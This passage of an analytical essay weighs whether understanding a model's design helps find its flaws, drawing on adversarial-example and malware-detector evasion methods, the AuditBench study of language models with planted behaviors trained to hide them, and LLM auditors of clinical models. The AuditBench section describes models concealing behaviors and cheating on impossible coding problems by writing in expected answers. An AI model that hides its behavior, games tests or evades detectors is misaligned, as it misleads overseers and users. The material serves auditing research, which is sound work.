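Here x₀ is the original malicious file, x is the altered one, g is the classifier's score for how malicious a file looks, and d measures how much the file has changed. A computer solves this much as it trains a network, by following slopes downhill, but it adjusts the input instead of the weights. The attack evaded nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks. It also worked with limited knowledge of the target, because the attacker could train a substitute classifier on similar data and attack that. Šrndić and Laskov later used the method to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

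The 0.025% figure shows that directed probing can mislead. The first attack was based on a hypothesis that suited the wrong kind of classifier, and its failure made the detector look safe. Biggio stresses that a failed attack doesn't show that no adversarial example exists. In one case he presents, a defense appeared to keep 94% accuracy under attack, but its accuracy fell to 0% when researchers corrected the attack.

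The double discovery shows that finding adversarial examples did not require one person's unusual insight or a lucky accident. If Szegedy had not published, the field would still have had Biggio's version. That partly supports the skeptic, but both groups followed gradients rather than probing at random. To do this, they needed the weights of the target or a substitute, and enough knowledge of the architecture to calculate how each input value affects the output, but they did not need to know what the network had learned.

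The skeptic's best reply is that a machine could follow slopes automatically, without understanding anything. I think this is largely right, and it exposes a limit of the 1/p formula, which assumes independent tries. A search that builds on its partial successes can find things that independent tries would never reach, and it doesn't need slopes. Biggio describes an attack that inserted pieces of harmless programs into malware, kept the versions that looked least suspicious to the detector, and repeated. It got past some commercial antivirus products. But someone still had to decide what such a search should look for. Szegedy's group looked for the smallest change that altered a label because they wanted to interpret the network, and Biggio's group looked for a disguise because they were thinking about attackers.

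### An explanation that made the search faster

About a year after the 2013 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks behave too much like the simple classifier that adds up weighted pixels. Many tiny changes to the pixels can then add up to a large change in the output. They attributed this behavior to design choices that make networks easier to train. Researchers had first suspected that the cause was the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

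This suggested a shortcut, the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the training loss for an image x with the correct label y, and θ is the network's weights. The computer works out whether raising each pixel slightly would raise or lower the loss, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises it. This takes one gradient calculation per image, whereas the original method ran a long optimization for each one. On images altered this way, one network misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits and another misclassified about 87% of small color photographs. The faster method also made it practical to train on adversarial examples, which had been too slow before.

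Here the explanation made each probe much faster. It didn't lead to the discovery, and it didn't raise the hit rate, since the slower method had already fooled the network every time.

The explanation may be wrong. It assumes that a network is linear in the region around an image, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that ordinary images and their adversarial versions fall in different linear regions, and that networks are more nonlinear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The shortcut still works because it only needs slopes that point roughly the right way.

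Someone might also have predicted the failure from the objective and the data. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks"*, reading notes from 2014, observes that the training images are very sparse among all possible images, with big gaps around each one. Nothing in training makes the network treat the points in those gaps consistently, so the network is doing what its designers built it to do. This is a good argument, but like the linear explanation, it came after the discovery.

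### When knowledge costs too much time

Even if knowledge raises the hit rate, applying it may take more time than it saves. If each informed probe takes c times as long as a random one, informed probing finds the failure sooner on average only if c is less than q/p, the informed hit rate divided by the random one. For the under-trained tokens in OLMo, ranking the candidates saves time on average as long as each test takes less than 46 times as long as a random one.

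Software engineers have studied this trade-off for decades, and their experiments repeatedly found random testing almost as good as more systematic methods. Böhme and Paul (2014), in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, worked out when random testing must be more efficient. They divide a program's possible inputs into regions, so that within a region either every input reveals an error or none does. One test per region is therefore enough. A random tester picks inputs without analyzing the program and often retests regions. An ideal systematic tester analyzes the program and never tests a region twice, but takes c times as long per test.

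The random tester starts faster and then slows down. With 100 regions of equal size and c = 2, the random tester has covered 55% of the inputs by the time the systematic one has covered 40%. They draw level at 80%, and after that the systematic tester is ahead. In general, a systematic tester who wants to cover a share x of the inputs can be faster on average only if

c < 1 / (e·x·(1 − x))

where e is about 2.718 and x is at least 63%. For 90% coverage the limit is 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one must take less than 41. For 99% coverage the limit is about 37. These are the most generous limits for any program. If all the regions are the same size, the limit for 90% is only about 2.6.

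Böhme and Paul also give a limit for testers who want to find as many errors as possible in a fixed time:

c ≤ (T/k) / (1 − (1 − s)ᵀ)

T is the number of random tests that fit in the available time, k is the number of regions, and s is the share of inputs in the smallest region that reveals an error. In their example for a closely related problem, a program has a million possible paths, and only one input in 100 million follows the rarest. With an hour available and 10 milliseconds per random test, a systematic test may take up to about a second, or 100 times as long. The rarer the rarest failure, the more time it is worth spending on analysis.

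These results depend on the assumptions that the number of inputs is finite, the same input always gives the same result, the analysis takes the same effort for each test, the tester can tell whether an output is correct, and neither tester knows beforehand which regions contain errors. The last assumption matters most here. The systematic tester knows only where the regions begin and end, whereas McCoy and colleagues had a hypothesis about where GPT-4 would fail, which is potentially much more valuable. The limits therefore don't apply to hypotheses like theirs.

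The regions are also much harder to draw for a neural network. Böhme and Paul mention a program with a branch that runs only if a variable equals 780,234. If the variable can take any of the 2³² values that fit in 32 bits, a random tester will need about 4.3 billion tries on average to reach the branch. Someone who reads the code needs only one try, so reading it provides 32 bits of information. A network might contain a similar condition in its weights, but usually nobody knows how to find it.

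### Hits that nobody recognizes

All these calculations assume that the tester recognizes a failure. This is the last of the four choices in a probe, and random testing requires it too. If a tester recognizes only a share r of the hits, the effective hit rate is p × r. A tester who recognizes one in 20 of the glitch tokens they see needs to try about 7,600 random tokens on average to find a truly weird one, and a tester who recognizes none will never find the failure, however common it is.

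Glitch-token failures are easy to detect automatically, because a program can check whether the model repeated the string. But Rumbelow and Watkins still had to decide whether answering "bsite" with "website" was the same kind of failure as answering with an insult, and their count would have nearly tripled if they had included all the confused tokens. Experiments with planted flaws avoid this difficulty because the experimenters know in advance what counts as a hit.

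Before a failure has a name, people can easily see it and move on. The creator of TPPStreamerBot wrote in the comments on *SolidGoldMagikarp* that he had once typed an unrelated username into a text-completion website and got back text containing the bot's name. He found this bizarre, but the connection to a wider pattern became clear only with the post.

Adversarial examples had a similar problem at first. Goodfellow writes that they did not interest most researchers while mistakes were still the norm in machine learning. It seemed remarkable that an invisible change to an image could fool a network only around 2013, when networks began to match people on some standard tests. A tester who had found the same images ten years earlier would probably have recorded them as a few more errors by a classifier that already made many.

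## How much background knowledge helps a search for flaws

Hit rates let us calculate how much a piece of knowledge would help Maria or Tom, but someone has to measure those rates first. Experimenters can do this by planting flaws and counting how often searchers with different kinds of help find them. Several studies from 2026 did this with AI systems as the searchers, and another simulated communities of scientists.

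The results are easy to misread because "help" can mean white-box access, knowledge about the flaw, or design understanding. Suppose the delivery company gives Tom a file containing all the millions of weights in Maria's parcel network. He now has white-box access, but he understands the network no better than before. If a colleague instead tells him that something is wrong with how the network handles color, he has no new access, but he will probably find the yellow-light fault quickly. The tip is knowledge about the flaw. It isn't design understanding, because it includes nothing about the network's architecture, objective, data or learned mechanism. The depot notes provide design understanding of the data without mentioning any flaw.

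### Planted behaviors in 56 language models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced 56 language models with planted flaws, whereas earlier studies had offered only a handful. Each model has one of 14 behaviors. Some, such as constant flattery, show up in almost any conversation. Others appear only with particular subjects or users. For example, one model subtly favors Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

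All 56 models come from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. The researchers planted each behavior in two ways. Some models learned it from 3,000 sample conversations that displayed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models then admitted the behavior when asked, so the researchers trained them to hide it, using a weaker method for some and a stronger one for others, which produced four versions of each behavior.

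The searcher was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have long surpassed. It questioned a model at length, then made at most ten guesses about the planted behavior. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues tried 13 sets of tools. They ran 896 investigations with each set, 16 per model.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behavior in 35.5% of investigations. The three best sets of tools raised this to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. All three were black-box, with a second AI model that wrote many varied prompts, sent them to the model under investigation and returned the answers. The five white-box tools, which read or altered the model's internal activity, did less well, and the results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model.

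| How the model learned and hid its behavior | White-box tools on average, compared with chat | Best black-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, weaker hiding | 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat | 86.6% |
| Documents, stronger hiding | 3.5 points below chat | 82.6% |
| Conversations, weaker hiding | About the same, near 34% | A modest gain over chat |
| Conversations, stronger hiding | 3.8 points below chat | At most 2.1 points above chat |

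These results most support the trial-and-surprise view. Running more tests, and more varied ones, helped investigators more than looking inside the network. White-box tools were still useful in some cases. On one version of a model that was skeptical of AI regulation, investigators succeeded in 1 of 16 investigations with chat alone, and in 8 and 14 with two of the white-box tools. But black-box tools raised the number to 15 on the same model, and they also exposed the favoritism toward Anthropic's researchers, where no white-box tool helped.

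The best tool's success also depended on how each model had learned its behavior, which no investigator knew. The tool's prompts resembled the documents that half of the models had learned from. On the other half, its success rate was only about 31%, judging from the overall figure of 58.0%. Someone who knew how a particular model had learned its behavior could have predicted whether the tool would work, which slightly favors design understanding. The tool's dependence on training is also a reason not to expect a success rate of 86.6% on a real system, since few companies will train a model on thousands of documents describing its flaws.

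The second AI model's instructions also included a hint, absent from the investigator's instructions, that the planted behavior was not toxic and was related to general worries about AI safety. The hint may have helped little, but it means variety alone might not explain the gain of over 20 points.

Investigators that had the same black-box methods but not the second model to write prompts found 34.5% to 35.0% of the behaviors, no more than with chat. In two thirds of the investigations where one of these methods was available, the agent never used it. This may be a weakness of a small agent, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the problem to shrink as agents improve.

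### When other people's hypotheses get in the way

One set of tools let the investigator chat with the model as usual and also read conversations from earlier tests. An automated tester had put each model through 106 ready-made scenarios, and another AI model had picked out the 50 most concerning or bizarre conversations for the investigator to read. This gave the investigator strictly more information than chat alone, but its success rate was lower, at 30.9% compared with 35.5%.

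Most of the scenarios gave the model an opportunity for high-stakes sabotage, and nobody had designed them with these 14 behaviors in mind. They did help investigators find one behavior that develops over a long conversation, agreeing with users who are wrong. Investigators found it in 41 of 64 investigations with the scenarios, compared with 17 with chat alone. But they found a model's strong concern for animals in only 37 of 64 with the scenarios, compared with 60 with chat alone.

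The investigation records show why. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to check ideas from the scenarios, such as whether the model had a goal of self-preservation. Agents with chat alone hardly ever raised that idea.

So hypotheses did guide the testing here, but away from the flaws. The same thing happened when researchers attacked a PDF detector with a method suited to a different kind of classifier and concluded that the detector was safe. The skeptic can use this as evidence that background knowledge sometimes hurts a search. It is less useful as evidence against design understanding in particular, because the scenarios expressed general fears about AI and contained no information about how these models were made.

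One white-box tool, meant to make the model more honest, did even more harm. It often led models to claim misbehavior they didn't have. Investigators followed these false leads, and their success rate fell to 22.3%.

The agents often had good evidence and still did not come up with the right idea. One planted behavior was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A white-box tool showed internal features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was very close to the planted behavior, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Another model became steadily more excited as a conversation went on. The scenario summaries described this plainly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check a hypothesis against evidence but hard to come up with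 the right one. In terms of the four choices in a probe, the agents chose the input well enough but did not recognize what they had found.

### A failure that nobody planted

The same study also uncovered an accidental flaw. After the first round of investigations, the researchers had an AI model scan 11,060 of the transcripts for strange behavior they had not planted. In 2,240 of them, the model under investigation kept writing after its answer ended and produced the user's next message, often as a reaction to that answer. All but five of these transcripts came from models that had received the stronger training to hide their behavior.

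The researchers then examined the training data and found a bug. On average, 11.2% of the examples for that training had a user's message where the model's answer should have been, so the models had learned to write users' messages. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments. Before the correction, the worst affected model had shown the problem in 66.3% of its responses to test prompts. Afterward the figure was 0.6%, and those few cases were false alarms.

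This is a clearer example of discovery by trial than most of the famous ones. The researchers scanned the transcripts without a hypothesis about this failure. The failure was common, appearing in one transcript in five. They used their knowledge of the training data only after finding the failure, to identify its cause and fix it. Knowing which models had received which training also greatly narrowed their search for the cause.

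### An auditor that knew the kinds of flaw

Telling an auditor what to look for can help it more than any tool. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested an AI auditor on models that predict how stroke patients will fare. They trained eight models on records from a large international trial of stroke treatment, using four model types, from logistic regression to neural networks, and two outcomes. Then they made three flawed copies of each model.

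These models express risk as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a bad outcome. Each flaw is a function δ that Liu and Yang added to a model's output f for a patient x:

f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x)

One flaw made the model underestimate the risk of a subgroup, such as patients who share two or three characteristics. Here δ is −1 for those patients and zero for everyone else, so a true prediction of 50% becomes 27%. Another flaw raised or lowered the log-odds by 1 at an arbitrary point, such as a particular age. The last kind reversed the effect of an established risk factor, with

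δ(x) = −2(f(x) − f(x_ref))

where x_ref is the same patient with the risk factor set to a reference value, such as "absent". If drowsiness adds 0.8 to a patient's log-odds in the original model, δ is −1.6, and drowsiness lowers the log-odds by 0.8 in the flawed copy.

The auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It could run calculations and ask for predictions on any patients it invented, but could not see the weights. It audited each of the 24 flawed models three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits. All three misses were on the same model, which had the weakest of the reversed effects, so 23 out of 24 models is a more accurate measure of its success. In 68 of the 69 successful audits, it listed the planted flaw first.

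Nobody told the auditor that a flaw had been planted, but its instructions asked it to list three kinds of problems: groups of patients with distorted predictions, effects in the wrong direction, and abrupt steps. Liu and Yang had planted flaws of these same three kinds. They acknowledge that the study therefore doesn't show what the auditor would find without being told what kinds of flaw to look for.

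Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary program, with no AI in it, to do the same job, and it found all 24 flaws. The program had no more access to the models than the auditor had. Its advantage came from what Liu and Yang knew. They had written a separate routine for each of the three kinds of flaw and supplied a list of ten established risk factors, which the auditor had to recall for itself. Even so, an early version found none of the planted subgroups in a trial run on simulated outcomes, and Liu and Yang had to improve its search.

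The program's perfect score fits the view that probing and understanding differ in degree. The people who wrote it used what they knew to decide which combinations of patient characteristics to search and what to count as a flaw, just as Maria's reading of the notes shaped the checklist that Tom runs. The search itself is mechanical, so it looks like undirected probing to anyone watching the program run.

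The auditor reported many problems besides the planted ones. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check against the models, 60% failed the test they had set in advance. Most of these failures described something real but too small to pass, and some were true only for certain patients. Liu and Yang could not find the remaining 164 (15% of all checkable reports) in the models by any measure they tried.

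The auditor made even more reports about the eight original models than about the flawed copies, with an average of 17.3 against 10.0. More than four fifths of all the reports were about steps, and the auditor listed the most for two types of model whose predictions are made up of small steps by design. Its instructions included the type of model each time. A person who understood that architecture would have expected the steps and probably ignored most of them. Here, understanding the design would have shortened the list for whoever has to read it, but would not have helped find more flaws.

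### What the weights added

Earlier the same month, Liu and Yang's *Computation, not weight access* (2026) had tested whether an auditor with a network's weights does much better than one without them, as should happen if access to weights were the same as understanding. The study used small neural networks, with between 105 and 38,401 weights, trained on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. Many of the networks contained a planted relationship, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high.

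GPT-6 Astra first received the weights as text, with no way to run calculations. It recovered the planted relationship every time in networks with 353 weights. With 3,457 weights, it recovered one kind of relationship in all three attempts but the other in only one of three. In the two failed attempts, it had complete access to the network but did not work out what it computed. It wrote that it could not carry out the calculation it had planned, and it used an approximation around a single typical patient instead.

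It succeeded in all 39 attempts with a calculator, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. In 12 of these attempts, it could only request the network's predictions, but it did as well as when the calculator also held the weights.

Liu and Yang also trained a network on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. The network learned to underestimate the risk for this group. The auditor found the group in all three attempts with the weights and all three without them. The later stroke study compared the two kinds of access only on two networks with no planted flaw. The auditor described those networks about equally accurately either way, but this is not direct evidence about finding flaws.

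Two programs without AI also searched for the women farmers, using only the model's predictions. One used a standard method for dividing data into groups and missed them. The other tried every combination of up to three characteristics, with an optional age limit, and found the group in under a second, though it wrongly put the age limit at 70. Liu and Yang already knew what form the planted group took when they chose those combinations. The AI auditor had to design its own search, and it placed the age limit correctly.

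Weights are not always redundant, though. Liu and Yang describe a study by Nusrat and Nusrat in which Claude Opus 5.5 found planted flaws in 16 of 18 small networks by reading only their weights. An auditor without weights did worse, but it could make only a limited number of requests and had no calculator. Liu and Yang think the amount of computation and the number of queries determine the outcome, which seems right for networks this small. But Llama 3.3 70B has nearly two million times as many weights as the largest of them, and its input is text instead of 20 numbers, so nobody can search its possible inputs in the same way. The weak results of white-box tools on the 56 language models suggest that people haven't yet learned to extract much from the weights of large models, not that those weights contain little useful information.

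### Scientists who choose experiments at random

In the stroke study, Liu and Yang asked the auditor to list relationships in the original models that doctors would not expect, then checked whether those relationships held in patients who had joined the trial later. Of the auditor's suggestions, 11% held up, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of characteristics. A standard statistical scan did better, at 28%, although its list was shorter and contained only its strongest candidates.

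In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman found the opposite in a simulation. Their simulated scientists explore an artificial world in which every object has 20 or 100 measurable properties. The objects might be aliens, for instance, with properties such as height, weight, brain size and memory test score. The objects fall into 2, 10 or 30 clusters, and within a cluster some properties are correlated.

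In each simulated experiment, a scientist picks one property and sets its value, for example by asking for an alien of a certain height. The computer samples an alien of that height from the artificial world, and the scientist records its other properties, or half of them in some versions. The scientist's theory is a small neural network that compresses all the properties into three or six numbers and then reconstructs the properties from those numbers. The reconstruction is accurate only if the network has learned which properties go together. After each experiment, the scientist updates the theory, and scientists in the same group share observations or theories.

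The groups differed in how they chose the next experiment. Some looked near observations that their theory already explained well (confirmation), others near observations it explained badly (falsification), and others where two scientists' theories disagreed. Some groups mixed these strategies. Another group looked for observations as different as possible from earlier ones, and the last chose at random.

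In 9,060 simulations by Dubova and colleagues, choosing experiments at random produced the theories that best described the whole artificial world. Seeking confirmation did worst, adding nearly twice as much error as seeking falsification. The ranking almost reversed when the researchers instead measured how well each theory explained the data its own group had collected. The simulated scientists who sought confirmation had gathered similar observations that were easy to explain, so their theories looked excellent to them.

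The ranking of the strategies stayed the same when Dubova and colleagues gave every scientist up to 100 random observations to learn from before the strategies began. They did this to test whether better starting theories would have guided the scientists well.

The Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026), which announced the study's publication in February, quotes Dubova on this "illusion of progress." But she also cautions there that it is too early for scientists to give up carefully designed experiments.

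The result supports the trial-and-surprise view, and the agents who read the ready-made scenarios made a similar mistake when they kept testing a narrow set of ideas. But the result applies poorly to a search for flaws. Dubova and colleagues judged theories by how well they described the artificial world as a whole. A rare cluster contributes little to that average, so a theory can miss it entirely and still score well. Someone looking for failures cares most about rare clusters, and might be happy to keep collecting cases that the current theory explains badly, even if this distorts their picture of everything else. In the stroke study, the aim was to find the few true relationships among many false ones, and random choice did badly.

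The simulated scientists' theories also contained only patterns in data they had already seen. Maria knew from her notes where the photographs came from, but the scientists had no comparable information about how the artificial world had been made.

### Who draws up the list of experiments

Tom's random search could find the yellow-light fault only because somebody had put yellow tints on his list of alterations. The simulated scientists had a similar advantage. Before their first experiment, they had a complete list of properties to control and the range of values for each, and that list included everything worth knowing about their world.

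Jessica objected to an early version of the study in 2022, arguing that a researcher needs at least a rough theory of what there is to sample from in order to sample at random. Without one, the researcher may believe a choice is random when an unnoticed assumption about what matters has determined it. Dubova and colleagues concede much of this in their paper. Their simulated scientists work in a space that someone has already limited, and the team says that theories may be useful for setting such limits, a use the simulation did not test. Dubova also replied under Jessica's post that perfectly theory-free experiments are probably impossible, but that perfect falsification may be equally hard.

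Once a list exists, choosing from it at random can correct for what people expect or want to find. A reader of Jessica's post gave an example from economics, where two camps disagreed about whether people play games as the standard theory predicts. Each camp ran experiments with games that suited its position and found what it expected, which led to the idea of testing the theory on randomly selected games. Jessica's own example comes from research on overconfidence, where people are asked whether Rome or New York is further south. Most people pick Rome because it is warmer, but New York is further south. A few questions like that would make everyone look overconfident, so a fair test would use a random sample of all pairs of large cities.

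It is easy to list large cities, but nobody has a list of all the situations in which a chatbot might behave badly. Someone must also decide where to search, since a random search of the vocabulary finds glitch tokens quickly and a random search of ordinary sentences hardly ever finds them. Because the simulation searches a bounded space, the skeptic can use it only to support choosing at random among tests that people have already thought of, while the dispute is mostly about how people think of those tests.

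Musslick, Hewson and colleagues, including Dubova, tested the early version of Dubova's result on less artificial material in *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research* (2023). They replaced the invented clusters with four established models of human thinking, such as one of how people choose between gambles. A program had to predict each model's behavior by choosing experiments, ten at a time for 50 rounds, and fitting a standard statistical formula to the results.

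Musslick and colleagues compared four selective strategies with random choice on each of the four models. In the 16 comparisons, the selective strategy did worse eight times, about the same seven times and better once. The one improvement came from falsification on the model of gambling, which reduced the error by about 2%. Choosing experiments on which two theories disagreed did worse on all four models, and on two of them it increased the error by more than a third. Musslick and colleagues attribute the poor results to narrow sampling, as Dubova and colleagues did, but conclude that the best strategy depends on what is being studied.

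The agreement between the studies makes it less likely that random choice won only because of a quirk of the first simulation. But the search space was bounded here too, since each model had three to six factors to vary and the researchers generated every permitted experiment before the search began.

### What every searcher already had

These experiments varied tools, access and rules for choosing tests, but everyone in a given study started with much the same information about what to look for. None of the experiments took that information away, although it is the knowledge that matters most to the causal premise.

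| Study | What differed between searchers | What they all had |
|---|---|---|
| 56 language models | Tools, some of which read internal activity | The news that someone had planted a behavior |
| Simulated clinical networks | Access to weights, ability to calculate | A request for the kind of thing that was planted |
| Stroke models | An AI auditor or a purpose-written program | The three kinds of flaw |
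| Simulated scientists | The rule for choosing the next experiment | A complete list of things to vary |

Even just knowing that a flaw exists helps a search. The agents that investigated the 56 language models were told to keep searching because there was definitely something to find. A tester who has seen nothing odd in a new product after an afternoon doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and may reasonably stop. But searchers who expect problems tend to find them. The stroke auditor was allowed to report no problems, but it listed at least one in 21 of its 24 audits of the original models.

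General knowledge also stayed constant. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra both learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including research on how AI systems fail, and the stroke auditor could use medical knowledge to judge which effects were in the wrong direction. Their success therefore shows that AI systems with a great deal of general knowledge can find flaws. This is good news for anyone who hopes machines will take over the search, but it is little evidence that a searcher without understanding could find flaws by undirected probing.

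The searchers in these studies had better or worse tools, but almost no specific knowledge of how the models were made. The stroke auditor knew the type of model and which patients it had learned from, but this information was the same in every audit of a given model. No investigator of the 56 language models saw any of the training conversations or documents, although reading a few would probably have revealed the behavior. To measure how much such knowledge helps, an experiment would have to give the training records to some searchers but not others.

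## How to count past discoveries fairly

The skeptical claim has a historical premise, about how people found the failure modes we already know, that experiments with planted flaws can't settle. To test it, someone would have to list those failure modes, find out how each was found, and count the results. The count would show what knowledge the discoverers used, but not whether they needed it. Nobody seems to have published such a count for deep learning. Researchers have counted discoveries in medicine and in military technology, and in each field two large studies reached opposite conclusions.

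### Two counts of new medicines

Drug companies search for medicines in two main ways. In target-based discovery, researchers choose a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that they believe matters in a disease, and look for something that acts on it. In phenotypic screening, they try compounds on cells, tissues or animals and look for a useful effect, without needing to know which molecule is responsible. Target-based discovery resembles testing guided by a hypothesis about mechanism, while phenotypic screening resembles black-box probing.

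David Swinney and Jason Anthony (2011) and Jörg Eder and colleagues (2014) each counted how researchers had found first-in-class medicines, which work in a way that no earlier approved medicine does. *Complementary Approaches to Existing Target Based Drug Discovery* compares the two counts. Swinney and Anthony's count favored phenotypic screening, and some readers wondered whether the move to target-based discovery had made the industry less productive. Eder and colleagues found that most of the medicines had come from target-based discovery.

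| | Swinney and Anthony | Eder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years of US approval | 1999–2008 | 1999–2013 |
| First-in-class medicines | 75 | 113 |
| Small molecules found through a target | 17 | 45 |
| Biologics, such as antibodies | 25, left out of the comparison | 33, counted as target-based |
| Phenotypic screening | 28 | 8 |
| Starting from a compound with known effects | No such category | 25 |

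A few medicines in each count fit none of these groups.

The count for phenotypic screening fell from 28 medicines to 8, even though Eder and colleagues covered all ten of Swinney and Anthony's years and more. At least 20 of the 28 must therefore have moved to another category or dropped off the list. Most of them probably moved to the category in the last row, which Eder and colleagues called "chemocentric". They reserved "phenotypic screening" for tests of many compounds with no target in mind. A chemist who modifies a known sedative to make a better one may also have no target, but starts from a drug already known to work.

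How biologics are counted matters just as much. Swinney and Anthony compared only small molecules. If they had added their 25 biologics to the target-based side, as Eder and colleagues did, target-based medicines would have outnumbered phenotypic ones 42 to 28, reversing their main conclusion.

The years each study covered did make some difference. If we leave out biologics and count the chemocentric medicines as phenotypic, phenotypic discovery leads by 28 to 17 in the first study and trails by 33 to 45 in the second. If the two teams classified the earlier medicines the same way, the last five years added about five phenotypic medicines and 28 target-based ones. This is plausible because, according to *Complementary Approaches*, target-based medicines took around 20 years to develop and the others around 25. A medicine approved in 1999 might date from the 1970s, when researchers knew far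 fewer targets.

The hardest cases to classify are screens that researchers designed with partial knowledge. Scientists base phenotypic tests on what they know about a disease or on medicines that already work, as *Non-clinical studies required for new drug development* explains. *The value of translational biomarkers to phenotypic assays* adds that in many successful projects, researchers already knew of a link between the effect they measured and patients' recovery. Maria's tinted photographs would be just as hard to classify.

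### Weapons and the length of history

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense wanted to know what its research spending had contributed to its weapons. Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 systems, including missiles, torpedoes and a transport aircraft, for science or technology that earlier systems had lacked. They traced each advance back to "events", each a new idea and the work that tested it. The final report, *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), lists 710 events. About 91% were technological. Only two, or 0.3%, came from undirected basic research, which is done to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem.

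The National Science Foundation, which funds much undirected research, sponsored its own study. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (National Science Foundation, 1968), known as TRACES, covers five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites and a chemical technique called matrix isolation. About 70% of the events it traced were "nonmission" research, which is close to what Hindsight called undirected.

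Hindsight's definition of undirected research includes forming a hypothesis and designing an experiment to test it, but leaves out a practical goal. Such research is very different from undirected probing, so neither study can show whether hypotheses help people find failures. The studies are useful here because they show how much a count depends on its rules.

The best-known difference between Hindsight and TRACES is how far back they looked. Hindsight ignored everything before 1945, which gave it a window of about 20 years. TRACES went back as far as the 1850s, and its history of ferrites, which computers used for memory, starts with crystal chemistry in 1895. A longer window favors undirected science because it takes longer to become useful. Hindsight's data showed that directed basic research was used in a weapon after about nine years, while some undirected research took 20 years or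 more.

Figures in a 2019 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine let us estimate the effect of counting only events from the last 20 years before an innovation. In TRACES, 70% of the nonmission events had happened earlier than that, but only 38% of the mission-oriented ones, which aimed at a particular application. Of 100 typical events, 70 would be nonmission, and the 20-year limit would leave 21 of those. Between about 19 and 30 of the other 30 would remain, depending on how many were late development work. The nonmission share would therefore fall from 70% to between 41% and 53%.

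The time limit alone thus reduces a large majority to roughly half, which is still far above Hindsight's 0.3%. Other differences must account for the rest. Hindsight studied improvements to existing kinds of weapon, which probably need less new science than the first electron microscope did. TRACES ended its histories when an innovation appeared, so it left out later engineering. In Hindsight, by contrast, 41% of the events behind the Lance missile and 60% of those behind the Minuteman II came after development had begun.

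Hindsight and TRACES also classified events differently. Hindsight always counted developing a new material as technology, whereas in TRACES it could arguably count as nonmission research. Each TRACES team classified its own events, without rules as detailed as Hindsight's.

Hindsight counted only new knowledge, and this matters most for a history of AI failures. The report acknowledges that undirected science had been of immense value over 50 years or more, and that uses of Newton's laws or Maxwell's equations would far outnumber its 710 events. But engineers had learned those laws at university, so these uses weren't counted. Similarly, knowing that language models learn to predict text might suggest a test, but this knowledge is so ordinary that nobody would record it as part of the discovery.

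The opposite mistake is to look back so far that every discovery can be traced to something somebody understood, such as how to build a camera. A one-week history of Tom's yellow-light fault would include only his checklist, but a two-year history would also include Maria's depot notes. No single cutoff is right, so it is sensible to choose two or three in advance and report the result for each.

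Counting every event equally creates another problem. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, the transistor was one of the few contributions that Hindsight credited to basic science, yet it counted for no more than a minor improvement. A history of AI failures would have the same weakness if it gave glitch tokens the same weight as emergent misalignment.

Each agency also got the answer that suited it. An early version of Hindsight's conclusions called the contribution of recent undirected research "very small". The National Science Foundation and another science office objected before its release, and, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, the wording was changed to say that research had contributed most when it was oriented toward a goal. In *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, Lane (2023) accuses the foundation of using very unscientific studies to discredit Hindsight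 in advance. The magazine article also suggests that the TRACES cases seem almost chosen to show science leading to innovation, and predicts that a repeat of Hindsight, which nobody has run, would give much the same result. People who count AI failures will have interests too, since a researcher who studies the insides of networks and a company that sells automated testing would prefer different answers.

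### What deep learning's record leaves out

Published papers are a poor guide to how people came up with a test. In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known") for presenting such a hypothesis as if it had come first. In a history of failures, this practice gives design understanding too much credit.

Tidy stories of accidental discovery distort the record in the other direction, and even honest witnesses forget. Betley forgot the wording of his question within months. Some of Hindsight's witnesses had to recall work from 20 years earlier, although the teams could also consult archives.

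The most serious gap in a history of discoveries is the missing record of probes that found nothing. Suppose a company's testers run 10,000 random probes and 100 probes based on knowledge of the training data. The random probes reveal 20 failures and the informed ones reveal ten. Two thirds of the discoveries in the company's history would then come from random probing. Yet 10% of the informed probes succeeded, compared with 0.2% of the random ones, so an informed probe was 50 times as likely to reveal a failure.

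Unreported probes can also make understanding look more useful than it is. If researchers publish the hypotheses that lead them to a failure and omit the nine in ten that lead nowhere, their hypotheses will seem much more reliable than they are. Hindsight had the same problem because its teams studied only research that had been used in weapons. The report acknowledges that the conditions it found behind successful research may not ensure success, since they may also have produced unsuccessful research.

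### A contest that counted its entries

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, is a rare case where someone recorded the number of attempts. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that the contest received 99 entries in two rounds and that 11 of them, or one in nine, won prizes. All 11 won third prizes because no entry met the standard for a higher one.

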